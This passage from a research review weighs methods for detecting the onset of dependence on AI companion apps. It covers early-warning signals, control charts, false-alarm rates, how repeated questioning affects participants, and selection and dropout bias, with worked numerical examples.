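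His depression scores rose abruptly around day 127, about four weeks after the dose reached zero. Autocorrelation and variance had been rising beforehand, and still showed this rise when the researchers removed slow changes in his average mood from the data. However, *Detecting long-lived autodependency changes in a multivariate system via change point detection* notes that the researchers judged the rise in autocorrelation from a graph and did not test whether it was significant. Coming off the drug might also have made his moods more volatile even without an approaching relapse. In a later confirmatory single-subject study, *Early Warning Signals Based on Momentary Affect Dynamics can Expose Nearby Transitions*, Wichers, Smit and Snippe (2020) found rising signals a month before a similar change.

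### How often the signals appear

Single cases can't show how often a signal misses an episode or gives a false alarm. Sensitivity is the share of people with an onset who had a signal beforehand. Specificity is the share of people without an onset who had no signal, so the false-alarm rate is 1 minus specificity. Helmich and colleagues collected both figures from the within-person studies. The table shows their results for rising autocorrelation in a sliding window. The results are ranges because researchers tried several settings.

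| Participants | Prompts | With a sudden change | Without | Sensitivity | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young adults at risk of mental illness | 1 a day, 6 months | 26 | 71 | 24–30% | 24–30% |
| People with bipolar disorder | 5 a day, 4 months | 15 changes in 11 people | 9 | 25–36% | 16–25% |
| People recovered from depression | 5 a day, 4 months | 19 | 18 | 37–42% | 6–22% |
| People starting treatment for depression | 5 a day, 4 months | 9 (improvements) | 32 | 44% | 27% |

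Among the young adults, the signal was as common in those who stayed well as in those who got worse, so it did not predict who would get worse. It did better in people who had recovered from depression, but still missed more than half of the relapses. Another study sent 42 recovered patients ten prompts a day, on three days a week for eight weeks. It found no rise in autocorrelation before any of 22 relapses, though the gaps between sampling days made the analysis less reliable.

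The recovered patients in the table were coming off antidepressants. Smit, Helmich and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Slowing Down in Momentary Affect as Early Warning Signal*, analysed 37 of them, who had each completed an average of 524 questionnaires. Across different versions of the analysis, rising autocorrelation or variance came before 32.9% of relapses. People who relapsed had more than three times as many significant signals as those who stayed well, so the theory may contain some truth. But the method is a poor warning system because it missed about two-thirds of relapses.

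The bipolar study shows how easily researchers can find a signal if they test enough variables. In *Anticipating manic and depressive transitions in patients with bipolar disorder*, Bos, Schreuder and colleagues (2022) followed 20 patients and tested 17 feelings and symptoms for each. At least one signal appeared before every episode, but patients without any episode had almost as many autocorrelation signals (4.3 on average) as patients had before a depressive episode (4.5). A signal raised the estimated chance of a coming depressive episode only from 36% to 46%. Four patients had two episodes each, and the feelings that gave a signal before the first often gave none before the second.

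Researchers disagree about why the signals do so badly. Cui, Olthof and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the research methods of early warning signals in clinical psychology*, argue that many studies did not meet the theory's conditions. The person must start from a stable resting state, which someone who cycles rapidly between mania and depression doesn't have. Researchers must also take measurements shortly before the change, and must measure whichever feelings are losing stability. If Cui and colleagues are right, better-designed studies could still support the theory.

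Helmich and colleagues are more sceptical. They note that even in ecology, where the idea has a longer history, a meta-analysis of 126 ecosystems found signals before only 13% of transitions. The theory predicts no signal if a sudden event, such as a bereavement, causes the change, or if a person drifts steadily from health into illness without becoming unstable. Because researchers rarely know which kind of change is occurring, they can explain away any missing signal. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the signals as a warning, even if the theory is correct, because they would need to know in advance what kind of onset to expect and which feelings to track.

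### Control charts

Early-warning methods remove slow changes in average mood before testing for instability, whereas a control chart tracks the average itself. Factories have long used these charts to detect when a machine starts to overfill or underfill bottles. For mood, the method measures a person's normal level and day-to-day variation during a healthy baseline period, then raises an alarm if later reports move too far from that level.

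Smit, Schat and Ceulemans (2022), in *The Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Procedure for Detecting Changes*, explain the version that has worked best for mood. Each day the researcher updates a running average,

$$z(t) = \lambda x(t) + (1-\lambda)\,z(t-1)$$

where $x(t)$ is the average of that day's ratings and $\lambda$ is the weight given to today. The running average starts at the baseline mean, $\mu$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, one terrible day hardly moves it, but a run of moderately bad days does. The alarm sounds when $z(t)$ exceeds

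$$\mu + L\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the daily averages during the baseline and $L$ sets how cautious the alarm is. A larger $L$ produces fewer false alarms but slower detection. This is the limit once monitoring is well under way, and the full formula makes it slightly tighter in the first weeks.

For example, Ben, the hypothetical light user whose need for the AI rose from week 4, had a mean rating of 1.1 over the first three weeks. If his daily ratings had a standard deviation of 0.8, the limit would be 1.57 with $\lambda = 0.1$ and $L = 2.56$. If he rated every day of week 4 at that week's average of 1.9, his running average would reach 1.52 by the end of the week, just below the limit. One day at week 5's average of 2.8 would then raise it to 1.65 and set off the alarm.

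### How well control charts predicted relapse

Two studies tested control charts on the same 41 people, who were coming off antidepressants and answered five prompts a day for four months. Of these, 22 relapsed. Smit and Snippe (2023), in *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence*, charted a single item, "I feel restless", using the first 28 days as the baseline. *Recurrence of depression can be foreseen by monitoring mental states* (2023) charted several other states.

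| What the chart followed | Alarm among the 22 who relapsed | Alarm among the 19 who stayed well |
|---|---|---|
| Worry and negative thoughts about oneself | 18 (82%) | 8 (42%) |
| Restlessness | 15 (68%) | 5 (26%) |
| Stress, irritation and restlessness combined | 10 (45%) | 2 (11%) |

These results are clearly better than those for early-warning signals. Of the 15 correct alarms for restlessness, 14 came before the relapse and 10 came at least a month before. Some of the correct alarms must have been luck, since a quarter of the people who stayed well also had an alarm. With only 19 people, the observed false-alarm rate of 26% is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 49%.

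The charts used information that a survey at the start would not have contained. People who later relapsed did not differ significantly from the others in their initial depression scores or in their average restlessness during the first 28 days, even though that average drew on about 140 prompts. A rise above their own earlier level distinguished them. The number of prompts mattered too, because the results in *Recurrence of depression can be foreseen by monitoring mental states* did not hold up when the researchers used fewer observations per day. This is the best evidence in the mood research that dense sampling can do something occasional questionnaires can't, although neither study tested whether a chart of weekly depression scores would have worked as well.

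Researchers can also chart how much someone's feelings vary. In *Monitoring emotional intensity and variability to forecast depression recurrence in real time* (2024), alarms based on variability preceded only 23% to 36% of relapses in this group but occurred in at most 16% of people who stayed well. For most of the emotions tested, combining these alarms with alarms based on the emotion's average level improved detection.

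The longer monitoring lasts, the more likely a stable person is to have a false alarm. Smit and Snippe chose their limit so that a stable person would have one about every 318 days on average. If false alarms occur at random, about 26% of stable people will have one in the 94 days after the baseline, which matches what happened. After a year, 68% would have had one. A chart that looks accurate over three months could therefore become a nuisance if it ran permanently on a phone.

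Bad days with an ordinary explanation can also distort the chart. Schreuder, Schat and Ceulemans (2026), in *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context*, adjusted for weekends and unpleasant events in simulated data. The adjusted charts detected a change up to 16 daily reports sooner, depending on its size. But when the simulation recorded some events wrongly, false alarms also came sooner. The researchers add that nobody has established how long an alarm must last before it warrants action.

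The researchers ran the charts on data they had already collected, although these papers describe "real-time" monitoring. Applying the rules day by day to old data is a fair simulation, since the chart uses only what was known at the time. But the researchers excluded people with too little data and people who relapsed within the first six weeks, and a live service would have to deal with both groups. Schreuder and colleagues report that another team has since used control charts to decide when to send people help.

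### Why most alarms would be wrong

In Smit and Snippe's study, 15 of the 20 people with an alarm for restlessness relapsed, so 75% of alarms were right. That figure depends heavily on the sample, in which more than half of the participants relapsed. If $p$ is the share of people who will have an onset, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-p)}$$

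Suppose a researcher monitors 1,000 users of AI companions, and 20 of them develop dependence in a given month. The alarm has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| | Develop dependence | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alarm | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 alarms (14%) are correct. A user with an alarm is still seven times as likely to be developing dependence as the average user, but a company that locked the account of everyone with an alarm would mostly lock out users who aren't developing dependence.

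The assumed specificity is realistic for a control chart, since one false alarm every 318 days means that about 9% of stable users would get a false alarm in a given month. The assumed sensitivity is more optimistic, because only the chart of worry and negative thoughts reached 80%, and it had the most false alarms.

Smit and colleagues argue in their tutorial that frequent false alarms are acceptable if they are easy to check. An alarm could prompt a few extra questions that evening. If this second check also had 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, about 13 true cases and 10 false ones would remain, so 57% of the people flagged twice would be developing dependence. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because a miserable week at work could trigger both alarms. The second check would also miss a few real cases that the first had caught.

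### What may not carry over to AI companions

Dependence may grow gradually, as in Shi and colleagues' account of how people stumble into it. Someone who turns to a chatbot a little sooner each month may never approach a tipping point, so there would be no slowing down to detect. A control chart can still detect a gradual rise, but later than a sudden one. With the settings used for Ben, and ignoring random variation, a sudden rise of one standard deviation would set off the alarm on the ninth day. If the same rise took 50 days, the alarm would come on day 39, after most of the rise had happened.

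Early-warning signals have another problem with ratings of dependence, which are close to the bottom of the scale for most people. Someone who answers 0 every day has no variance in their ratings. When they start to answer 1 or 2 on some days, their variance rises along with their average, so the supposed warning comes at the onset instead of before it.

The baseline is probably an even greater problem. In the antidepressant studies, researchers knew that participants had recovered and when they planned to stop their medication, so sampling could start while people were well. Few people begin answering prompts a month before they install a companion app, so the baseline may already include heavy use. A chart built on Ana's ratings, which stayed near 6 for all six weeks, would have a baseline near 6 and never raise an alarm. If a user's dependence were already growing during the baseline period,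 the chart's limit would be too high.

Researchers of bipolar disorder have a way to avoid this. *Predicting Affective Episodes in Bipolar Disorder Using Statistical Process Control Analysis* applied control charts to patients' movements and began the baseline only after clinicians had confirmed that a patient was not in an episode. Clinicians cannot do the same for dependence on AI until there is an agreed threshold for it.

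The baseline must also be long. Schat, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting the Onset of Depression With Limited Baseline Data Only*, recommend at least 50 days. That baseline alone would last longer than any of the companion trials described earlier. For people with a week of data or less, they tested a method that makes up for the missing days with data from other healthy people. It detected more real changes than a chart based only on the person's own few days, with similar overall accuracy. Researchers could try this with users of AI companions, but they would first need to collect months of daily ratings from users who are not dependent.

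Schat and colleagues also show how hard it can be to interpret an early alarm. They applied a control chart to data from the man who gave up venlafaxine, and it first raised an alarm on day 54, which was 73 days before his relapse. But his dose had started to fall on day 42, so the chart may have detected a reaction to the lower dose. Similarly, an alarm about a companion user might come from a reaction to a breakup or an app update, and some of these reactions would pass without leading to dependence.

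Dependence on AI also has no diagnostic interview to mark its onset. To date a relapse, the researchers in the antidepressant study required a rise of at least 8.5 points on a depression questionnaire that lasted three weeks or led to a change in treatment. Three raters also had to agree, from interviews and participants' notes, that the worsening mattered. Until a similar standard exists for dependence on AI companions, researchers can't check whether a chart's alarms predict its onset.

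First onsets are hard to study even in depression, where such interviews exist. The Dutch project WARN-D followed about 1,750 young adults for two years to build a warning system. According to Universiteit Leiden's *Machine-learning competition on forecasting depression in young adults* (2026), the project finished collecting data after nearly five years of work and opened a competition in January 2026 to find the best predictive model. Its results should give a better idea of how well these methods work in people not already known to be close to a relapse.

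Researchers would also have to decide what to chart. Smit and Snippe could predict depression from restlessness because the two are different. If a researcher charts how much someone needs the AI and defines onset as a sustained rise in that need, the chart can detect onset but not predict it. Earlier signs might include opening the app in milder moods or preferring to confide in the AI, but nobody has tested either. Smit and Snippe charted restlessness partly because, in a pilot study of seven patients, both of those who relapsed said they had felt more restless beforehand. Interviews with people who have become dependent on a companion could likewise suggest what to chart.

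## Whether repeated questions change what people feel and do

A warning system of this kind needs people to answer questions about themselves every day for months. Answering may change what they feel and do, an effect psychologists call measurement reactivity. The prompts could therefore cause some of the onsets of dependence a study was meant to detect, or prevent others that would have occurred without them. Trials that randomly varied the prompts have found at most small effects on mood, but none appears to have involved users of AI companions.

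### How a prompt could affect companion use

Suppose Ben's phone asks him at nine each evening how much he needed the AI that day. He had been reading and hadn't thought about the app, but now he is holding his phone and can open the app with one tap. A reminder like this would increase use. The effect would matter most for random prompts, which reach people while they are doing something else and which researchers need to detect distress at separation from the AI.

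Answering the question can also make Ben think about his habit. After two weeks he may notice that he opens the app whenever he has argued with his brother, and decide to ring a friend instead. Or he may start to worry that he has a problem, and talk to the chatbot about that too.

Participants can also infer from the questions what researchers disapprove of. For example, asking how often they have tried and failed to chat less could suggest to them that chatting is a problem. Users who sense disapproval may chat less, or may chat as much as before but report less of it.

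Finally, receiving prompts about how she feels five times a day may make a lonely person feel less alone. This may be why loneliness fell in the Jessie trial even among people who only rated it. If the prompts feel like attention, they could reduce someone's need for an AI companion until the study ends.

Repeated questions could lead one user to chat more because of the reminders and another to chat less out of embarrassment, so the average effect could be zero even though both users changed.

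### Trials that varied the prompts

In *Exploring reactivity effects of self-monitoring prolonged grief reactions in daily life*, Franzen and Lenferink (2025) studied 184 Dutch adults who had each lost someone three to six months earlier. A randomly assigned group answered questions about yearning, numbness and other grief reactions five times a day for two weeks, while the rest waited without prompts. Interviewers scored everyone's grief before and after on a scale from 10 to 50. The average fell from 29.7 to 26.8 in the prompted group and from 29.7 to 27.4 in the waiting group. After adjustment for starting scores, the groups differed by a non-significant 0.82 points (standard error 1.15). They did not differ significantly in depression or post-traumatic stress either.

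Earlier studies without a waiting group had also found that grief eased while participants received prompts, which could look like a benefit of self-monitoring. In this trial, grief eased about as much in the waiting group, which received no prompts, although a difference between the groups of about 3 points, or 0.4 standard deviations, can't be ruled out. Participants had completed an online self-test for grief before they joined, so even those in the waiting group had recently examined their feelings.

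Franzen and Lenferink suggest that prompts may help people with more severe grief, because those people were more likely to improve. But the analysis combined both groups' prompted periods and had no unprompted comparison. Regression to the mean explains the result at least as well.

Other researchers have varied the number of prompts. Eisele, Vachon and colleagues, in *A Mixed-Method Investigation Into Measurement Reactivity to the Experience Sampling Method*, randomly assigned students to three, six or nine prompts a day for 14 days, each with 30 or 60 questions. Among the 151 students they analysed, positive mood fell from 4.74 to 4.63 on a seven-point scale. Negative mood and rumination did not change significantly. Neither the number of prompts nor questionnaire length affected these trends. Ottenstein, Hasselhorn and Lischetzke (2024), in *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment*,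 compared three prompts a day with nine in 313 students over one week. Mood showed no trend in either group. Students in both groups became more certain of what they were feeling, and to the same degree.

These null results are narrower than they seem. Let $h(f)$ be the average effect of sending $f$ prompts a day, so that $h(0)=0$. A trial with three and nine prompts estimates

$$h(9) - h(3)$$

If the first one or two prompts each day produce the whole effect, $h(9)$ equals $h(3)$ and the trial will show no difference, however large the effect is. Franzen and Lenferink's trial is smaller than Ottenstein and colleagues', but it is the only one of the three that estimates the effect of being prompted at all.

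De Vuyst, Dejonckheere and colleagues (2019), in *Does repeatedly reporting positive or negative emotions in daily life*, varied the content of the questions instead. Ten times a day for a week, 90 students rated either positive emotions, negative emotions or mostly bodily states such as thirst and itching. None of the three sets of ratings showed a trend. In all three groups, depression scores fell after the week and returned to their earlier level a month later. Because scores also fell in the group that rated mostly bodily states, the drop probably came from taking part in a study, or from answering the same questionnaire a second time, rather than from rating emotions.

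People may also react to repeated questions in opposite ways, which an average would hide. Ottenstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Conner and Reid in which frequent prompts about happiness made people with low depression or neuroticism happier, while people high in either became happier with infrequent prompts. Eisele and colleagues did not find this pattern, but their sample was small for such a test. They also note that Conner and Reid asked only about happiness, and that a questionnaire on one subject may affect people more strongly than one covering many. A study that asks people six times a day how much they need their AI would be closer to Conner and Reid's.

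In interviews with 50 of the students in Eisele and colleagues' study, 64% said that taking part had made them more aware of their emotions. One had not realised how often she felt irritated. Yet ratings of emotional awareness at the prompts fell from 3.76 to 3.49. Perhaps awareness rose in the first few days and the effect then wore off, or perhaps the students mainly remembered a few striking moments. Most (80%) said they had not changed their behaviour or routine. The changes others described were mostly to avoid missing a prompt, such as putting off going swimming.

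The clearest change was in the variance of each person's positive mood ratings, which fell by about 26% over the fortnight, probably because students settled into habitual answers. This is a problem for the early-warning signals described in the previous section, which depend on rising variance. The fall would hide a real increase of 35% over the same fortnight, since $1.35 \times 0.74$ is almost exactly 1. It would also delay the alarm on a control chart, because an unusually variable baseline widens the limit.

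### Habits that people may want to cut down

People mostly want to keep their mood as it is, whereas a companion user may want to chat less. Stone (2026), in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, notes that some treatments use self-monitoring to change behaviour, for instance to get people to sit less and move more. Counting chats with a companion might likewise reduce them.

The evidence does not show that repeated questions consistently reduce drinking or smoking. Ottenstein and colleagues cite one study in which alcohol use rose during repeated assessment and another in which prescription drug misuse rose, but two others in which drinking did not change. In an experiment with adults trying to quit smoking, the frequency of prompts had no effect on the desire to smoke. A reported rise in drinking could mean that the questions made people think about drinking, or that people became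 more honest or better at counting their drinks.

There is less evidence about phone use. Bilston and colleagues collected screen-time records before and after their week of prompts, but averaged the two to estimate each person's usual phone time. The study had no unprompted group, so even a clear difference between the two records would have been hard to attribute to the prompts.

Treatments usually add things that a research prompt lacks, such as a goal and a display of progress. Researchers can therefore limit reactivity by not showing participants their own data during the study. Ottenstein and colleagues promised their students personal feedback but withheld it until the students had finished. Withholding data can't prevent a reaction in people who join because they hope to cut down, since they may keep count themselves.

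### Changed behaviour or changed answers

A fall in reported chatting could mean that people chat less or that they answer differently. Toledo, Schneider and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these explanations for physical activity in *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior*. For a week, 315 American adults wore a motion sensor on the thigh and answered five prompts a day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to report their activity over either the past two hours or the past five minutes. The table shows how many more minutes of activity per hour participants reported than the sensor recorded.

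| Period that people reported on | First day | Fourth day | Seventh day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past two hours | 15.2 | 11.9 | 13.6 |
| Past five minutes | 20.5 | 20.0 | 18.8 |

Some of the gap arises because the sensor counted only steps, while people also reported other activity. The change over time is more informative than the gap, because recorded activity stayed fairly stable while the two-hour group's reports drifted downward during the week. Without the sensor, a researcher would have concluded that people were becoming less active. The five-minute reports overstated activity more but showed no significant drift, so they are better suited to tracking change within a person.

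A question such as "how long have you chatted since the last prompt?" resembles the two-hour version, so its answers may drift even if chatting stays the same. Researchers could detect this drift by comparing the answers with a usage log. Questions about need are harder to check because no device records need. Stone describes research in which people who answered anxiety questions repeatedly came to apply a higher standard before agreeing that they were anxious. If the same happens with "I needed the AI today", ratings could stay level while dependence grows.

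### When the study creates the use

In many of the companion trials, participants were told to chat with the AI, which is a far stronger intervention than any survey prompt could be. Participants in the French trial were asked to have a personal conversation every day, and those in the 28-day ChatGPT trial were required to chat for at least five minutes. This assigned chatting is the treatment being tested and should be distinguished from measurement reactivity, although both can make a study unlike ordinary life.

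If everyone in a randomized trial answers the same questions, any effect of the questions themselves, known as reactivity, occurs in both groups and largely cancels out when researchers compare them. It cancels less well for questions about missing the AI, which mean little to someone who was never given one. A study of existing users without a comparison group can't cancel reactivity this way, but it can observe natural use. Dependence shows partly in when people open the app, how long they stay, and whether they skip a day, and assigned use takes those choices away.

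Assigning people fixed sessions with a companion can make those with little interest chat more than they want to and keen users chat less. Researchers could avoid much of this by offering a companion to a randomly chosen group and letting them use it as they please. Heavy use would then be the participant's own choice, but the trial would have to be large because many people would barely use the companion.

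### Checking for reactivity among existing users

The most direct check is to send prompts to a random half of a group of companion users for four weeks and give everyone a dependence questionnaire at the start and end. Suppose 400 people who already use a companion agree to take part and share their usage logs. The single-session group in Kirk and colleagues' trial could not be used for this check, because its members had signed up for a different study. With 200 people in each half, the smallest detectable difference would be 0.28 standard deviations before adjustment for starting scores, using the same formula as for the Replika and French trials. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 1,570 people in each half. The comparison also would not detect any reaction to the first questionnaire, because both halves complete it, and it could not identify which individuals had reacted.

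Randomising the number of prompts, say two a day or six, keeps everyone in the sampling study but has the limitation described above. A finer version would randomise each prompt. At four set times a day, software would decide at random whether to send one, and researchers would use the log to check whether the user opened the companion in the next half hour. Over 14 days, 100 users would supply 5,600 occasions. If people opened the app 6% of the time without a prompt and 9% of the time with one (invented figures), the difference would be more than four standard errors, treating the occasions as independent. This design is a good test of whether prompts act as reminders, but it would not detect slow reflection on the habit. A prompt might also only bring forward a chat that would have happened later that evening, so researchers should compare total use as well.

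Researchers could also adapt De Vuyst and colleagues' design, asking half the users about their need for the AI and the other half, equally often, about sleep and meals. The students' ratings in that study were hard to compare because each group rated different things, but here researchers could use logs to compare both halves on the same outcome.

A run-in period, in which participants answer prompts that the researchers later discard, can remove early reactions from the data. Toledo and colleagues cite a ten-day study in which women took about 796 extra steps on the first day, and another in which older adults sat less for the first two or three days. Studies disagree on whether first answers about feelings are unusually high. Eisele and colleagues found no distinct first-day effect, but the declines in positive mood and awareness lasted about six days, so a run-in of at least a week seems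 sensible.

How much this matters depends on the size of the rise researchers want to detect. If novelty had added 0.6 to Ben's ratings in his first week, his baseline mean would have been 1.3 instead of 1.1, which would have delayed the alarm on the control chart described earlier by only one day. But the chart would have missed a lasting rise to 1.6, which it would otherwise have detected after about four weeks. A run-in does not correct for reactions that last, and it discards a week of ratings when someone's dependence may be starting.

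Logs from before the study are cheap to obtain, because users can often export old records after they enrol. People could not have altered that earlier use in response to a study they hadn't heard of. For the same reason, the researchers in the 21-day Replika trial waited until the final interview to request chats. A simple comparison of use before and after prompting begins is still risky, since people may volunteer when they are chatting unusually often and then return to normal. The unprompted half solves this. If $m$ is average daily minutes, the effect of the prompts is

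$$(m_{\text{after}} - m_{\text{before}})_{\text{prompted}} - (m_{\text{after}} - m_{\text{before}})_{\text{unprompted}}$$

If use fell from 40 minutes to 34 among prompted users and from 40 to 36 among unprompted users, the prompts would account for 2 of the 6 minutes. A user embarrassed by the questions might also move her chats to another app, so the log should cover the whole phone.

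## Who joins a sampling study and who drops out

A comparison of prompted and unprompted users can detect reactivity only in people who agreed to take part. Some people never hear of the study, some decline, some ignore individual prompts, and some leave before the end. If people at risk of dependence do any of these more or less often than others, the study's estimate of how often dependence begins will be wrong, and its findings about what precedes dependence may be wrong too.

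### From invitation to first answer

Researchers who recruit by advertisement rarely know who saw the advertisement and didn't respond. Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding light on participant selection bias in Ecological Momentary Assessment (EMA) studies*, had this information because they invited members of an American internet panel who had already answered other surveys. They offered up to $100 for a week of six prompts a day. Of the 3,014 members they analysed, all aged 50 or over, 877 (29%) agreed to take part, but 193 of these never answered a prompt. The panel itself included only about 12% of the people its organisers had approached. The table applies these rates to 1,000 people.

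| Stage | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Approached for the panel | 1,000 |
| Joined the panel | 124 |
| Agreed to the sampling study | 36 |
| Answered at least one prompt | 28 |
| Answered at least half the prompts | 26 |

Some people who refused to join a permanent panel might have accepted a one-week study, so the real losses may be smaller.

The people who agreed to join were not typical. The researchers' model predicted that 66% of women under 55 with incomes above $100,000 and complete confidence using a keyboard would join, against 2% of men over 75 with incomes below $30,000 and no confidence using one. Companion users are presumably comfortable with phones, so their health may matter more than their confidence with technology. Of the members who rated their health highly, 37% agreed, compared with 21% of those who rated it poorly. Among people with low life satisfaction, 24% agreed,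 compared with 31% of those with high satisfaction, although this difference did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance.

In an experiment with 74 students, *The impact of incentivization on recruitment* found that promising personal feedback made people more likely to join but attracted those who were already more interested in the topic. A study of AI companions that promised to tell people about their AI habits might therefore attract mostly users who already suspected a problem. These users would also be the most likely to change their habits because of the questions.

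### Who answers and who stays

Two recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, examine what young people do after being invited to a study. *Readdressing the Ongoing Challenge of Missing Data in Youth Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Drexl, Ralisa and colleagues, 2025) combined 285 samples with 17,441 participants. *Adherence to ecological momentary assessment studies in children and adolescents with psychopathology* (Henry, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) covered 130 studies and separated young people with psychological problems from those in the general community.

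| Sample | Agreed to join | Prompts answered | Stayed to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All young people (Drexl and colleagues) | 67% | 72% | 97% |
| Community (Henry and colleagues) | 67% | 74% | 92% |
| Psychological problems (Henry and colleagues) | 82% | 74% | 88% |

Henry and colleagues counted anyone who stopped answering before the last day as a dropout, which may explain their lower retention rates. Young people with psychological problems were more willing to join, perhaps because many heard about the study from a clinician, but they were also more likely to drop out.

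These averages are a poor guide to any single study. Drexl and colleagues estimate that in a new youth study, anywhere from 23% to 98% of invited people could plausibly agree to take part, and compliance could be as low as 41%. The number of people who agreed was reported for less than a third of their samples.

The largest analysis of studies without an age limit is by Wrzus and Neubauer (2023). It covered 477 articles and found average compliance of 79%, according to Davanzo, d´Huart and colleagues (2023) in *Study Features and Response Compliance in Ecological Momentary Assessment Research*. Financial incentives were the only design feature that clearly went with better compliance. However, Drexl and colleagues count three meta-analyses, including this one, that found incentives benefited compliance and two that found no benefit. *Compliance in Ambulatory Assessment Studies* (2021), an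 analysis of 488 studies, found lower compliance in studies with more prompts or more days.

Compliance may depend on how researchers pay participants as well as whether they pay them. In Henry and colleagues' analysis, studies that rewarded participants for answering had better compliance than those that paid a flat fee, a difference equivalent to 75% versus about 64%. But these are comparisons between studies, and teams that design careful rewards may also be better at sending reminders. Drexl and colleagues also cite the concern that people paid for every answer may tap through the questions without thinking.

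Evidence on the number of questions is also mixed. In the youth samples, acceptance was 61% for 20-item questionnaires and 53% for 40-item ones. But the larger studies tended to have both longer questionnaires and lower acceptance, so something else about them, such as less personal recruitment, may explain the difference. *Remote Measurement-Based Care Interventions for Mental Health*, a review of psychiatric studies, found that more prompts lowered the response rate but more items did not.

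Having a diagnosis makes little difference to compliance overall, but earlier reviews cited by Henry and colleagues found lower compliance in people with psychosis and in people with substance use disorders. The substance use finding comes from *Compliance with ecological momentary assessment protocols in substance users* (Jones, Remmerswaal and colleagues, 2018), which pooled 126 studies. Substance users are the nearest available comparison for dependent companion users, but not a close one, because someone who is drunk may not notice their phone, while someone absorbed in a companion app is already holding it.

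### When the missing answer is the one that matters

Reiter and Schoedel (2023), in *Never miss a beep*, explain why some missing answers are harmless and others are not. If the app crashes at random, the remaining answers are still a fair sample, and the data are called "missing completely at random". If older participants miss more prompts, and nothing else affects who answers, researchers who know everyone's age can correct for it. This is called "missing at random", even though the pattern is not random. If people skip the mood question because their mood is bad, whether an answer is missing depends on the unrecorded mood itself. These data are "not missing at random", and no adjustment based only on the recorded answers can fully correct for this.

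Reiter and Schoedel followed 592 Germans across about 26,750 prompts, using surveys and phone sensors to measure 402 things about each person and situation. These measures partly predicted which prompts people would miss, so the gaps were not completely random. The best predictor was how often the person had answered before, followed by context such as being at home or at work. The study can't show whether people's feelings at the time also affected whether they missed a prompt, because those feelings went unrecorded.

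If a companion user misses more prompts when she feels bad, the missing answers could hide part of the onset of dependence. Suppose a woman's need for the AI is 2 out of 10 in calm periods and 8 in bad ones, and two in every ten prompts arrive during bad periods. She answers 80% of prompts in calm periods and 40% in bad ones. A month later, the share of prompts that arrive during bad periods has doubled.

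| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her true average need | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| The average of her answers | 2.7 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Prompts she answers | 72% | 64% | |

The data understate the rise by about 30%. Her falling response rate is itself a clue, although a busier job would also lower it.

Dropout can cause a larger error. Suppose 200 users start a study and 40 of them become dependent. Half of those 40 drop out before the researchers can record the change, and a tenth of the other 160 also drop out. Of the 164 people who remain, 20 are dependent, so the researchers find a rate of about 12% instead of the true 20%. The study's 82% retention rate would still look reassuring in a published paper.

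The bias reverses if contented light users get bored and leave first. If half of the 160 go but only a tenth of the 40, then 36 of the remaining 116 are dependent, and the study reports 31%. In general,

$$\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{s_D}{s_N}$$

where $p$ is the true share who become dependent, $\hat p$ is the share among those who stay, and $s_D$ and $s_N$ are the shares of dependent and other users who stay. Only the ratio of $s_D$ to $s_N$ creates bias. A study that lost 60% of both groups would still get the rate right, though less precisely.

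The direction of the bias from dropout probably depends on the study's design. When a trial provides a free companion, keen users have a reason to stay, so indifferent users are more likely to leave. A study that only sends questions to existing users offers no such reward, and those who are ashamed of their habit may stop answering.

Dropout also distorts tests of warning signs. If a control chart raises an alarm in week five, and the user leaves the study in week six and becomes dependent in week seven, the researchers have no record of the onset. They must either exclude her or count a correct alarm as false.

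Researchers often check for this kind of bias by comparing the first questionnaires of those who stayed and those who left. *Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2022) reports a Chinese trial of a mental health chatbot in which only 54% of the 247 randomised participants provided follow-up data. At the start, those who left had not differed significantly from those who stayed in depression, anxiety, mood or insomnia. This is somewhat reassuring, but people may leave because of what happens to them later. In the antidepressant studies described earlier, people who went on to relapse had not differed significantly at the start either.

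### How companion studies choose their participants

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026), the longest follow-up of a companion experiment, resurveyed 114 of 149 adults (about three-quarters) a year after a five-week study of social and emotional AI use. People who had reported stronger practical, social, entertainment or escape motives for using AI had more problematic use a year later. Using AI to manage feelings explained more of this link than frequency of use did.

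Similar shares of the people told to chat daily (69 of 89) and the people who carried on as usual (45 of 60) returned for the follow-up. That makes the two groups easier to compare, but people with problematic use may still have been more or less likely to return than people without it. The researchers measured problematic use only at the follow-up, so for some people it may have begun before the first survey.

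Published dropout rates can combine people who left for different reasons. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, which recruited through a paid research platform, Fang and colleagues excluded data from anyone who missed the daily task for three days in a row within a week, or who averaged fewer than ten messages a session. The message rule removes people with little interest in the chatbot. The three-day rule could also remove people who grew uneasy about their use and took a break, and a study of dependence needs data from such people.

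Guingrich and Graziano report that 28 people left the three-week Replika trial, 25 of them before the second weekly survey and 16 of them from the word-game group. People who leave early provide little data that could help explain why they left. De Freitas and colleagues expected to lose half their participants and offered $15 to those who completed all seven days. As they note, unequal dropout between groups doesn't affect the comparison of loneliness before and after a chat. However, the average change describes only people who were willing to keep chatting.

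Many studies also exclude the people who may be most at risk. Deng and colleagues excluded anyone who had a serious mental health condition or was in psychiatric treatment. Quan and colleagues, who recruited through university mailing lists and social media, excluded people receiving psychological or psychiatric treatment. The Chinese chatbot trial excluded people in therapy because therapy might have interfered with the results. These rules protect participants and simplify the analysis, but they make severe dependence less likely to appear in the samples.

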